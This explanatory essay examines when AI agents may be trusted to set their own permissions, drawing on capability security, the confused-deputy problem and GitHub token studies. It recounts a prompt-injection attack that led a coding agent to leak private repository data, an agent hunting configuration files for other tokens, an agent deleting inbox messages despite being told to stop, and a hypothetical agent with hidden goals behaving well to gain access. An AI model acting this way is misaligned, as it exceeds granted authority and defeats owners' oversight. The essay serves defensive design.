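# When should a capable agent be trusted to set its own permission boundaries?

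## What does it mean for an agent to set its own permission boundaries?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal it was given. It can read files, run commands, send messages or change records in other systems, and someone or something has to decide which of these actions it is allowed to take. For most of the history of computing, people decided this in advance by writing rules and handing out credentials. Developers now also let agents take part in the decision. Some agents ask for more access when a task needs it, some draft their own limits, and a few designs let the agent widen those limits without asking anyone.

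The problem is older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder noted in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that running programs sometimes need to request changes in access, which makes protection much harder to reason about. To find out whether a user called O'Hara can get access to a certain file, one must check O'Hara's current access, then whether O'Hara may change the file's access rules, then whether O'Hara may change who may change them, and so on. Similarly, an agent that cannot read a file but can edit the list of who may read it effectively has access to the file.

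### How an agent acts

A language model produces only text, so it needs other software to act for it. In the usual method, described in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a developer gives the model a list of tools and describes the inputs each one takes. The model writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in the inputs. Separate code runs the operation and returns the result to the model as text, and the cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools. Because every request has to go through code outside the model, that code can block it. The component that does this is called the enforcer. It checks each action against the rules in force and blocks any they don't allow.

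Most tools also need credentials. GitHub, a service where programmers store and discuss code, checks the token sent with a request, regardless of who or what sent it. The token carries permissions, each of which is an allowed operation on a given resource, such as writing to one repository (a project's store of code). An agent's scope is the set of permissions in force for it at a given time.

Authority is broader than permission and covers everything the agent can cause to happen, directly or through other programs. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) takes the distinction from the computer scientist Mark Miller's thesis. For example, an agent with permission to write to a single repository also has authority over a public website if an automatic process publishes whatever is added to that repository.

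Security engineers have long held that a program should have only the permissions its current task needs, a principle known as least privilege. Practice falls well short of it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a survey of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed.

An agent acts on behalf of one or more principals, meaning people, organisations or programs whose instructions it gives weight to. In a typical deployment, an agent's principals include the user who types the request and the company that set up the agent. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "principal" more broadly, for any entity to which a system grants access. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that the user who wants a task done, the model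 that picks an action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may be separate entities. Older access rules mostly treated them as nearly the same entity.

Different parties can decide an agent's scope, enforce it, and choose actions within it. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a documentation page for the coding agent Codex, separates these jobs. A sandbox limits what commands can technically reach. An approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask, and another setting determines whether the user or a reviewing agent answers. Whoever answers is the approver, meaning the person, rule or separate model that decides on a request for wider scope or on a single action.

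All agents choose actions, but an agent that sets its own permission boundaries also takes over some of the decision about which actions are allowed. Enforcing those boundaries is a separate matter, since a limit that only the agent enforces holds only as long as the agent chooses to follow it.

### A coding assistant with a broad token

Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that works on GitHub through the GitHub MCP server. The server offers GitHub's functions as tools under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The user has given the assistant a "classic" personal access token with general access to repositories. That token gives the assistant roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on any repository the user can access. Such rights, which a program can use just by naming a resource, are called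 ambient authority.

The user asks the assistant to summarise the open issues of one repository. Issues are bug reports and requests, and anyone may file them on a public repository. The assistant needs only two read-only tools on that repository for this task, though the token allows more. Next, the user asks it to fix a failing build, meaning that the project's code no longer compiles or passes its automatic tests. The assistant must now write code. The task after that may be in a different repository.

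GitHub recommends newer "fine-grained" tokens, which an owner can restrict to chosen repositories and permissions. A fine-grained token that could only read the one repository would give exactly the access needed for the summary, but it would make the build fix impossible. Some people keep the broad kind for ordinary reasons. For example, they cannot use a fine-grained token to contribute to a public repository they are not a member of.

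An agent's owner cannot work out the right scope for its permissions beforehand, because that scope depends on what the user asks for. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents with phone apps, for which this is more or less possible. An app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions before anyone installs it, and others can inspect the code to see whether the list is justified. For agents, the paper gives the example of a user who asks for a comment on a numbered issue on GitLab, a service much like GitHub, and then for a summary of the same issue. The agent needs write access to one comment box for the first task only. Wiping its memory between the two tasks and working out a fresh scope would be secure, but the agent would lose everything it had learned. If it keeps its memory, something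 must derive the new scope while text from strangers is in the agent's context.

### From fixed rules to self-granted access

Designers have answered this problem in at least eight ways, which run roughly from the least to the most decided by the agent.

When the rules are fixed, the agent has no say in its permissions. GitHub (2025) lets the owner of an MCP server switch on individual tools by name or put the whole server into read-only mode. For the summary, the owner would list the two reading tools. The build fix would then fail until the owner changed the list.

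In many everyday set-ups, the owner grants a broad set of tools and lets the agent choose which to use. In the running example, the assistant holds 40 tools and uses two because it judges that two are enough. The server hides tools that a classic token does not cover (GitHub, 2026), but a broad token leaves many visible. The assistant has no formal power over its scope, but only its own judgement keeps the summary task read-only.

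An agent can also start with few permissions and ask a person for more when it needs them. The assistant would begin with read access and request permission to write when it reached the build fix. GitHub's server supports something similar through what its *Server Configuration Guide* calls scope challenges, which occur when a tool needs a permission the user has not granted. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode that asks for approval before most file edits, shell commands and network connections. People tire of these prompts, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of them.

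A further step is to have the agent draft its own scope and have a separate program enforce it. An agent told to fix the build might write that it needs only to read and change code in this one repository and read the build logs. If it writes this list before it opens any issue, nothing a stranger has planted in an issue can influence the list.

Some systems let an agent narrow its own permissions freely but require approval to widen them. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of Progent, a 2025 system that tightens an agent's policy automatically. Under this arrangement, the assistant could drop its write access as soon as it had pushed the repair, but would have to ask to get it back. The asymmetry is sensible because a mistaken narrowing may stall a task but seldom gives anybody new power to do harm.

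Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent may widen its scope within an envelope, an outer limit that its owner fixes in advance. In their worked example, the user has 50 repositories, and the envelope covers reading and writing code in all of them. The assistant takes write access to one for a limited time when the build fix requires it. This access draws on a budget, and no human has to approve it while the budget lasts. Certain combinations of permissions are forbidden however much budget remains. GitHub's server offers a cruder version called "dynamic discovery", in which the model starts with a few tools for finding other tools and switches on whole sets as it needs them. The token behind those tools keeps the same broad permissions throughout.

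Alternatively, a second model can decide whether to approve the assistant's request to write by weighing it against what the user asked for. The working agent decides no more here than when it asks a person, so this arrangement could come earlier in the order, but it is placed late because no person takes part in the individual decision. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer it. OpenAI says it uses a separate reviewer because the main agent is under pressure to finish the task, and therefore to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. Most of Anthropic's paid plans now start in this mode, according to its announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

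In the most extreme case, the agent grants itself access. Both companies offer a setting that comes close, in which the agent runs without approval prompts and can use almost anything the machine and its credentials allow. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends it only for isolated containers and virtual machines. With this setting, a person still grants the agent its very broad access. A clearer case would be an assistant that controls the user's browser, opens GitHub's settings page and issues itself a new token. Agents have moved towards this without being designed to. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes an agent that hit an authentication error and, instead of asking, began searching configuration files for other tokens it might use.

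Real products mix these arrangements. In Claude Code, the user's explicit prohibitions apply in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts, and Anthropic says that asking the model in chat to change the mode has no effect. A user can therefore let the agent act freely within the boundary without allowing the boundary to be changed through the conversation.

### Why an agent might overstep

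An agent may exceed what its principals wanted for three quite different reasons, and a safeguard against one may be useless against another.

The most ordinary way for an agent to overstep is by mistake. Anthropic separates honest mistakes, such as taking a shared resource for a private one, from overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. In both cases the agent is trying to help the user but misjudges. In one logged case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code), and it ran a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. The assistant with the broad token could easily do the same while tidying up after a build fix.

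The second reason is manipulation by others, usually through prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads in the hope that the agent will treat it as an instruction. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this on almost the same set-up as the running example. The researchers filed a malicious issue on a public repository, then had the repository's owner ask an agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted text, collected information from the owner's private repositories, including the owner's salary, and published it in the public one. The agent ran on Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, and the server code had no bug for GitHub to fix. Developers cannot simply train agents to ignore every instruction they come across. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has to learn from documentation how its tools work, and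 that it may need to follow a link to another issue to summarize one well. They distinguish a useful change of course from an attack by where the instruction came from and how much it changes.

Finally, an agent might have goals that no principal gave it and that training failed to remove. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it was not seeing this in practice, though it tested every model for it before release. The case deserves separate treatment because such an agent could behave well for as long as doing so brought it more access.

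The arrangements protect to different degrees against injected text, error and deliberate misuse by the model. A token that could only read one repository would have stopped the GitHub attack whatever the model had come to believe, as Parkinson and colleagues point out. It would also have stopped a blunder or a deliberate theft, but the agent could not have used it for a later task in another repository. A scope that the model drafts before it reads anything should hold up well against text injected later. It protects much less against error, since a model that has misunderstood the task will probably draft the wrong scope, and a model with aims of its own could request the access those aims require. An attentive person can catch either problem, but the agent usually writes the explanation that person reads. Anthropic had the same difficulty with its reviewing model, so it removed the agent's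 prose from what the reviewer sees to prevent the agent from persuading it to make a bad decision.

Whether a capable agent should be trusted with its own boundaries is too coarse a question to answer without specifying which decisions about scope may pass to the agent, for which actions, and on what evidence. Dropping write access after a repair is a different decision from acquiring it, and acquiring it for one repository is different from acquiring the right to delete all fifty. The evidence must also match the decision. A hundred build fixes in which the assistant asked for no more access than it needed would be fair evidence about its errors on build fixes, but very little evidence about what it does after reading an issue written to hijack it.

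## What does the confused-deputy problem show about who should hold authority?

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a forerunner of the attack that Invariant Labs staged on a GitHub assistant. In the late 1970s Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, lost its billing records when its own compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run) overwrote them. Hardy calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed. Nobody had broken into the system, the compiler's code did what its programmers intended, and the operating system applied its access rules correctly.

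### How the compiler destroyed the billing file

The compiler sat in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare also wanted to know which language features people used, so the compiler recorded this in a file called STAT in the same directory. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in the directory where it was installed.

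SYSX also held the billing file, BILL. A user who had learned the file's name gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler then asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. Because the compiler had its licence, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

No check failed, because the operating system checked only whether the compiler could write to BILL, which the licence allowed. The user could not write to BILL, but the operating system did not check the user's rights once the compiler's were sufficient. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who had started it and the licence, and it had no way to indicate which of them a request relied on. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that is led to use its own legitimate authority for someone who lacks it.

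The obvious repairs do not work. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but the programmers wrote the output code before that directory name existed, and some users might have legitimate access to it. It could refuse the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever another was added. Hardy concludes that the code was correct when written and became wrong when the compiler got its licence. An agent's owner runs the same risk when adding a tool for one job, because the agent's existing operations on names supplied by other people now run with the extra access too.

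A narrower licence would not have solved the problem either. If the compiler had been able to write only to STAT, the billing records would have survived, but a user could still have named STAT as the output file and destroyed the statistics. Least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but users can still cause the deputy to misuse the authority it has.

### Why an access list cannot tell whose authority is in use

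Most operating systems keep an access-control list for each resource, which records who may use it and how. When a program names a resource, the system checks the list for that program or the account it runs under. The system therefore gets the name of the resource separately from the right to use it. At Tymshare, the user supplied the name, and the right came from the licence.

Combining the two parties' rights does not help. If the system required both the user and the compiler to have the right to write to a file, the compiler could no longer record statistics, because users have no access to STAT. If either party's right were enough, the compiler could again overwrite the billing file. Tymshare tried a third way, a system call that let a program "switch hats" and state whose authority it was using. A request to open BILL under the user's hat would fail. But some applications soon needed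 more than two hats, and access to things other than files used different mechanisms. By then, the rule for opening a file had grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants the right to use it. The compiler would come with a capability for STAT. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would write there without handling a file name. A user with no right to write to BILL could not supply a capability for it. The ambiguity disappears because whoever picks the file also supplies the right to write to it.

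Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that access lists and capabilities differ in how rights may change and in how a program refers to the resource it wants. For years many people regarded the two as the same information sorted differently, because in a table with a row for every program or user and a column for every resource, each column is an access list and each row is a set of capabilities. Such a table is a snapshot, they say, and leaves out both differences. With access lists, a program has to refer to resources by names from some shared directory, which anyone can write down, whereas capabilities let it do without those names.

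Access lists give programs ambient authority, so a program never chooses which right it is using. Miller and colleagues compare this to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens automatically for anyone allowed through. If doors require keys, a deputy can keep one key for its own records and another for the user's file, but a deputy that tries every key until one fits is as easy to confuse as before. A stronger rule, that nobody can name a resource to the deputy without handing over the right to it, prevents accidents like the one at Tymshare.

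Hardy was senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind a capability-based operating system called KeyKOS, so his report that such systems were usually smaller than their list-based equivalents deserves some caution. He also warned that systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. That warning matters for agents because almost all of them work on systems built around accounts and access lists.

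### How a capability is obtained, weakened and withdrawn

In a capability system, an agent cannot gain access to something just by learning that it exists. Miller's *Robust Composition* (2006) lists the only four ways one program can get a reference to another. It may have had the reference when the system started (initial conditions). It may have created the other program. Its own creator may have given it the reference when creating it (endowment). Or a third party that already holds references to both programs may pass it the reference (introduction).

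All access therefore derives from earlier access. An agent can make new things and use them, but it can reach an existing repository only if somebody who already has access to both the agent and the repository decides to connect them. Widening an agent's boundaries therefore always involves a second party, and the designer can choose who that is.

That party doesn't have to pass on all its authority. It can place a small program in between that forwards some requests and drops others. For example, the program might let an agent read a file but ignore its attempts to write to it. Passing on a weaker version of a right is called attenuation.

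Revocation works in much the same way. Suppose an owner wants to lend an agent a repository for an afternoon. The owner creates two linked programs, a caretaker and a switch, gives the agent the caretaker and keeps the switch. The caretaker forwards the agent's messages to the repository until the owner turns the switch off. If the agent has passed its reference to a helper, the helper loses access too, because the agent could only pass on the caretaker. David Redell described this scheme in 1974. The resource might still return a direct reference to itself through the caretaker, bypassing the switch. Miller prevents this with a "membrane", which wraps every reference that crosses in either direction in its own caretaker.

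Some researchers have nevertheless written that capability systems cannot revoke access. Jerry Leichter, whom Frantz (2015) quotes on a cryptography mailing list, complained that *Capability Myths Demolished* "cheats a bit" by answering each objection with a neat extension to the model. The complaint is weak on revocation, because any user of a capability system can write a caretaker as an ordinary program. It has more force against looser uses of the word "capability". Miller and colleagues concede that capabilities cannot be revoked or confined if they are like keys that a holder can copy and give to anyone.

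A GitHub token works for whoever sends it, so it is closer to a copyable key than to one of Miller's references. It is also a string that a language model can read and write, so if it appears in the model's context, injected text can try to get the model to repeat it. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues doubt that anyone can rely on such agents to keep a secret, in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation. Capability operating systems address this by keeping the real references in a protected table and showing a program only positions in the table, which are useless to anyone else. An enforcer can likewise hold the token and let the model refer to "tool 3" instead.

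Revocation also cannot take back what an agent has already read, whatever the design. Switching off the caretaker prevents further reading, but the agent may still repeat what it read before.

The caretaker also shows why the difference between permission and authority matters. The agent in the example never had permission to use the repository, only permission to use the caretaker. A list of everyone with permission on the repository would therefore omit the agent, although it could read and write to the repository all afternoon. Miller concludes that an audit of permissions alone can fail even when everyone involved follows good practice. He adds that it is unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege means least permission or least authority. An agent's owner cares about limiting its authority, but the settings page displays its permissions.

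### Can anyone tell where a right will end up?

Before letting an agent change permissions, an owner would like to know whether some sequence of changes could give the agent a right it should never have. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no general method can determine this.

Their model is a table like the one above, which they call an access matrix. It has a row for each subject (an active program or user), a column for each object, and a set of rights in each cell. The matrix changes only through commands. Each command tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of steps. A step can enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or an object. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. A right "leaks" if some sequence of commands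 can enter it in a cell that did not have it. Since ordinary sharing counts as a leak, anyone checking for leaks first removes the subjects they trust and then finds out what the rest could do.

The proof uses the matrix to simulate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Harrison and colleagues represent each cell of the tape by a subject and order the cells by making each subject the owner of the next. The symbol in a cell is a right that the subject holds over itself. The machine's current state is another right, held by the subject at the machine's present position. Each move of the machine is a command that tests for these rights and replaces them, and the command creates a new subject when the machine moves past the last cell represented so far. The right that stands for the final state therefore leaks exactly when the machine reaches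 that state. A method that could always detect leaks could then tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state, and no procedure can do that.

According to a footnote by Miller, the theorem shows that it is possible, and "depressingly easy", to design rules for changing permissions that make safety impossible to verify. It does not show that nobody can ever verify an access system, as people often assume. Harrison and colleagues said that one may still prove a particular system safe. They also showed that safety can always be decided if no command can create anything, as in any system of fixed size, though deciding it probably takes exponential time. A real agent with a finite number of repositories is in this position, so the obstacle is the amount of computation.

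*Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Bishop, 1988) reviews later research on which features make the question undecidable. It remains undecidable when all deletion is forbidden, even if each command makes only two tests, but becomes decidable if each command makes only one. It is also decidable in a class of systems where a new subject never has more rights than its creator and types of subject cannot create one another in a circle.

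The take-grant model is the best-known tractable case. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, represents a system as a graph whose arrows carry rights, including "take" and "grant". A subject with the take right over a node can copy any right that node holds, and a subject with the grant right over a node can give it any right the subject holds. Subjects can also create new nodes and remove their own rights. If every node is an active subject, one node can obtain a right exactly when another node already holds it and a chain of take and grant arrows, pointing in any direction, connects the two. Checking this takes time proportional to the size of the graph, even though subjects can create new nodes without limit.

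The quick answer is pessimistic because it assumes that all subjects cooperate, so every right held anywhere in a connected group counts as available to every member. Snyder therefore also defined theft, in which no original owner of a right grants it away. Snyder still allows owners to help the thief in other ways, because an owner "could be duped into participating", as a confused deputy is.

An agent that can edit its own policy is a subject whose commands change the matrix. The permissions it may eventually hold depend less on its present scope than on the rules for making edits. A reviewer who looks at edits one at a time may approve a series of harmless changes that together release a forbidden right. However, the owner can choose edit rules whose consequences are easy to work out. If every scope the agent writes has to fall within a fixed envelope, the owner knows the most it can be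 permitted without tracing the possible sequences of edits. The same is true if the agent can only remove permissions, but the owner has to be careful about what counts as removal. In the 1976 model, a command can test only whether a right is present, so deleting a right never makes a new action possible. Many real policies also contain prohibitions, and an agent that deletes the line "never touch the payroll folder" has widened its scope.

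Permissions alone do not determine authority, which also depends on what the programs along the way will do. Miller shows that taking into account the behaviour of programs one understands can give tighter bounds on authority. The caretaker's owner can read its twenty or so lines and see that it never hands out the repository itself. Nobody can read a language model in that way, so it is prudent to assume that the model might do anything its connections allow, and to put the behaviour one relies on into small programs around it.

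### The language model as deputy

Miller's definition of authority exactly describes the GitHub attack. In his example, Bob has no permission to write to the password file, but he may talk to Alice, who does. Alice writes whatever Bob requests, so Bob has authority to write to the file. Likewise, a stranger who can file a GitHub issue may talk to the assistant, whose token opens the owner's private repositories. To the extent that the assistant follows instructions it finds in issues, anyone with a GitHub account has authority over those repositories, even though no list of permissions would show it.

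The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers have tried to detect planted instructions, to train models to give them less weight, and to mark for the model which text is data. The agency objects that all of these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. The Record, reporting on the guidance, adds that the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not apply to language models.

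That applies to only part of what those fixes do. An assistant whose only capability is for reading the issues of one public repository is still safe from the GitHub attack, because naming a private repository in a planted instruction does not give the assistant access to it.

The difficulty comes when a task needs several capabilities at once. Tymshare's programmers could write into the compiler that statics go to one file and debugging output to the other. In an agent, the model instead chooses at each step which tool serves which purpose, based on text that may include a stranger's. If it can read a private repository and post public comments, both for good reasons, an instruction to "include the contents of the settings file" can lead it to post private contents publicly. By matching a name in the text to a capability it holds, the model has separated naming from permission again. Bucci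 and colleagues see the same fault in any grant that covers many resources, because the holder has to pick the resource in a separate step. They recommend deriving a narrower grant for the single resource and using only that. A classic token that covers fifty repositories is one of these broad grants.

An experiment shows how much protection comes from withholding access. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* ("capability" here means access to a tool), Iyer and Babu (2026) built a simulated office with 100 tools for email, calendars and files. They added a gate that hides a risky tool, such as one that sends email or deletes files, until the next step needs it and a trusted source has confirmed a relevant fact, such as the recipient's identity. They first tested the gate with a simple program that obeyed every planted instruction for which it had the tool. When the program could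 see all the tools, every attack succeeded. When it saw only the tools needed for the next step, risky or not, 25% succeeded. With the gate, none did, and the gate blocked no task that legitimately needed a risky tool.

Seven commercial and open models, from Claude Opus 4 to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, then produced identical results, 25% without the gate and zero with it. This uniformity is weak evidence of how easily the models were fooled, because a quarter of the tasks put the dangerous tool on a very short list, and the test software forced the models to choose a tool where it could. The experiment confirms that a model cannot call a tool it does not have, but the defence failed when the researchers allowed planted text to forge the confirmation.

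Iyer and Babu also say that their gate does not prevent misuse of a tool after proper authorisation. In one of their tasks, an assistant has to answer an email from Dana about a budget, and the sending tool becomes available once the assistant has read that email. If the email contains planted instructions, they enter the model's context just as the gate opens. Limiting the tool to replies to Dana would keep the answer from going to a stranger, but the assistant could still tell Dana something confidential.

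Stricter capabilities cannot prevent this last kind of failure, because the agent is using the right resource with properly granted permission. For example, an assistant repairing a failing build needs to change code in the repository. It might read in a code comment that the build will pass once a certain security check is gone, and delete the check. The owner granted access to the repository, and the task required this type of edit. The assistant's mistake was to misjudge what its principal wanted, which no token can specify. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the agency's advice for such cases, which is to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and to consider not using a language model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable.

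## What can rules written in advance guarantee, and where do they fail?

Withholding a tool or a token protects an agent's owner only if someone has decided correctly what to withhold. The oldest way to decide is for a person to write rules before the agent starts, and for a mechanism outside the model to enforce them. Much of the thinking behind this approach goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, which listed eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. They wrote that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, and they offered the principles as warnings. If part of a design violates one, its designers should review that part carefully.

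### The case for fixed rules

Fixed rules are attractive because they hold regardless of the model's reasoning, nobody can argue with them, people can inspect them before use, and someone is accountable for them.

A rule holds regardless of the model's reasoning if the enforcer checks every access to every resource, which Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation. A rule against writing to a repository then stops the write whatever led the agent to attempt it. Training a model never to write there only makes the write less likely. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a model refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. They compare relying on such a model to building memory protection on a processor feature that works only some of the time.

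The guarantee covers only what the enforcer can detect and interpret. An agent that operates a web browser acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks cannot distinguish closing a window from deleting a repository. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website, where the difference is visible. Complete mediation also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, which an enforcer lacks when a model mixes its user's text with a stranger's. Saltzer and Schroeder were also sceptical of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, as a "don't ask again" button does, because the authority behind it may have changed.

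Whether an agent can argue its way around a rule depends on where the rule is placed. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished protection from merely preventing mistakes, and a safeguard that someone can deliberately bypass only prevents mistakes. An instruction in an agent's prompt is this weaker kind of safeguard. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. If the agent's mail credentials had not allowed deletion, its interpretation of her instruction would not have mattered.

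A rule that is immune to argument must also use terms that a simple program can check. "Never delete anything" does not, because something has to decide which tools delete things. Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 classify tools by their names, descriptions and inputs. In a simulation of "never" rules, the rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked. When Yan ran the model ten times on each of ten deliberately difficult tools, its labels for what the tool does varied for five of them. Yan concludes that this classification is too unreliable to be a security boundary on its own. The test used ordinary descriptions, but a malicious supplier could write a misleading one.

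Ordinary use does not reveal the errors that open unwanted access, because people seldom try improper routes. Reviewers have to find these errors by reading the design, so it must be small and simple. Saltzer and Schroeder added that a mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance of it, so that outsiders can review it too. A ten-line policy for one repository can be simple enough to review, but the large commercial clouds now have tens of thousands of permissions. Smith (2012) writes in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* that least privilege became a staple of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation "failed to thrive". Inspection and reliable enforcement depend on those two principles.

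Saltzer and Schroeder defined a principal as the unit of accountability in a computer system. A written rule usually has an author and a date, so an owner can establish after an incident who allowed what, but only if somebody actually made that decision.

### Why rules grant more than a task needs

Almost nobody had chosen the permissions behind the figure that Parkinson and colleagues cite for over-privileged GitHub workflows. A workflow is a file of automated jobs, such as building and testing the code after every change, and GitHub gives each run a temporary token. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan et al., 2022) examined 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories and found that the token could write to the repository as well as read it in 99.8% of the workflows.

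GitHub's default at the time was full read and write access, and only 900 workflows, or 0.2%, set permissions themselves. The setting was also new, since GitHub (2021) announced it in April of that year and Koishybayev and colleagues selected repositories by their activity up to July. The 99.8% figure therefore mostly reflects how many people left the default unchanged. It also doesn't show how many workflows could have done without write access, because Koishybayev and colleagues counted that access as excessive on the principle that such automation should not change code. Some of the workflows presumably did need to write, since the repositories were chosen because a workflow had already acted on them.

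The statistic is therefore weak evidence that rule writers misjudge what a task needs, but good evidence for another of the 1975 principles, fail-safe defaults, which denies access unless a rule allows it. People quickly notice a mistake in such a rule because it usually blocks something legitimate, whereas a mistake in a rule that lists exclusions lets something through and may go unnoticed for years. GitHub (2023) called its old default too permissive and made read-only tokens standard for new repositories, but left existing repositories unchanged. That June, GitHub (2023) reported that many workflows still had a token with full write access that they did not need.

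Careful developers also grant more permissions than their workflows need. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) examined 12,915 jobs in workflows from GitHub's most popular repositories and found that 46.3% were over-privileged. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one because it counts jobs instead of workflows and covers better-known projects. The paper's main example is a job with three steps. The first fetches the code, the second lists the files that a proposed change affects, and the third checks those files and posts comments on the proposal. Only the third step needs to write to the proposal, but GitHub sets permissions for whole jobs, so the second step can also write to it and could approve the change. In March 2025 an attacker took over the component that performs the second step and made it print credentials into workflow logs. The attack affected an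 estimated 23,000 repositories.

The needs of a single step can vary too. The component in the middle step must read the proposal when a proposed change starts the workflow, but it needs no permission when newly added code does. Moazen and colleagues' system, Granite, therefore applies a separate rule to each step for each triggering event. It keeps the real token away from the steps and uses it only for requests that the rule allows. In the over-privileged jobs the researchers tested, this removed write access from about 83% of the steps that had it. Every job that ran normally still worked, except one that Granite blocks by design, and the steps took 7.9% longer on average. Much finer rules are therefore practical when the program is fixed, though Granite does not control other credentials or stop a step from misusing permissions it legitimately has.

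Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) reports that identities, meaning the accounts of people or programs, use only 1% of their permissions. It draws on more than 500 risk assessments and covers the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which together offer over 40,000 permissions. Microsoft sells a product that finds and removes unused permissions. The figure can also mislead because more than half of the identities were "super admins", which hold every permission. A super admin who uses 400 of 40,000 permissions has used 1% and may still be a busy administrator. Some unused permissions are also for rare events, such as restoring a backup. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) gives 2% for the following year, across 209 million identities.

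The inactive accounts are more worrying than the 1%. Over 80% of the programs' accounts were inactive, and more than 60% of all identities had not used any permission in 90 days. Many of these probably belong to finished projects, and nobody has an immediate reason to remove them. An agent's leftover permissions could easily accumulate in the same way.

### How friction wears rules down

Even a well-chosen rule can become less effective once people have to work under it. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated this in their principle of psychological acceptability, which holds that protection should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly.

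Rules written in advance do little to limit an agent when they are too broad, as some are in Claude Code. In its manual mode, users can write an allow-rule, which lets a certain type of shell command run without a prompt. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reported that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow anything run through a language such as Python. The Python rule looks narrower, but it permits nearly as much, because a Python program can delete files or send them across the network. Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule effectively removed the limit. If they are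 shares of those with a rule, about half did.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. Anthropic published these figures while making its automated reviewer the default, so it had a reason to make manual approval look bad. The figures also include sessions in isolated containers, where Anthropic recommends bypassing the checks. They still suggest how rules weaken over time. A prompt interrupts someone's work, the user adds an exception to finish the task, and the exception then applies to every later task.

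Anthropic responded partly by overriding some of its users' rules. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores any allow-rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, because such a rule would let commands skip the reviewing model. The rule stays in the settings file and applies again when the user switches to another mode. Narrower rules still take effect before the reviewer sees a command. Anthropic has also added "hard denies", actions the reviewer should never approve even if the user requests them, such as sending secrets to an outside service. Organisations can add their own. To take one of these actions, a user must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Hard denies resemble fixed rules, but a model has to recognise that an action falls under one, so some forbidden actions may still get through.

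### What happened when users wrote the rules

Programmers may be unusually impatient with prompts. Yan tested whether people without a software background would do better with rules in plain language. Yan recruited US residents online in August 2026, excluded people who worked in the software industry, and analysed data from 113 participants.

Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 lounge pass, to read the user's bank transactions and to permanently delete an old work timesheet.

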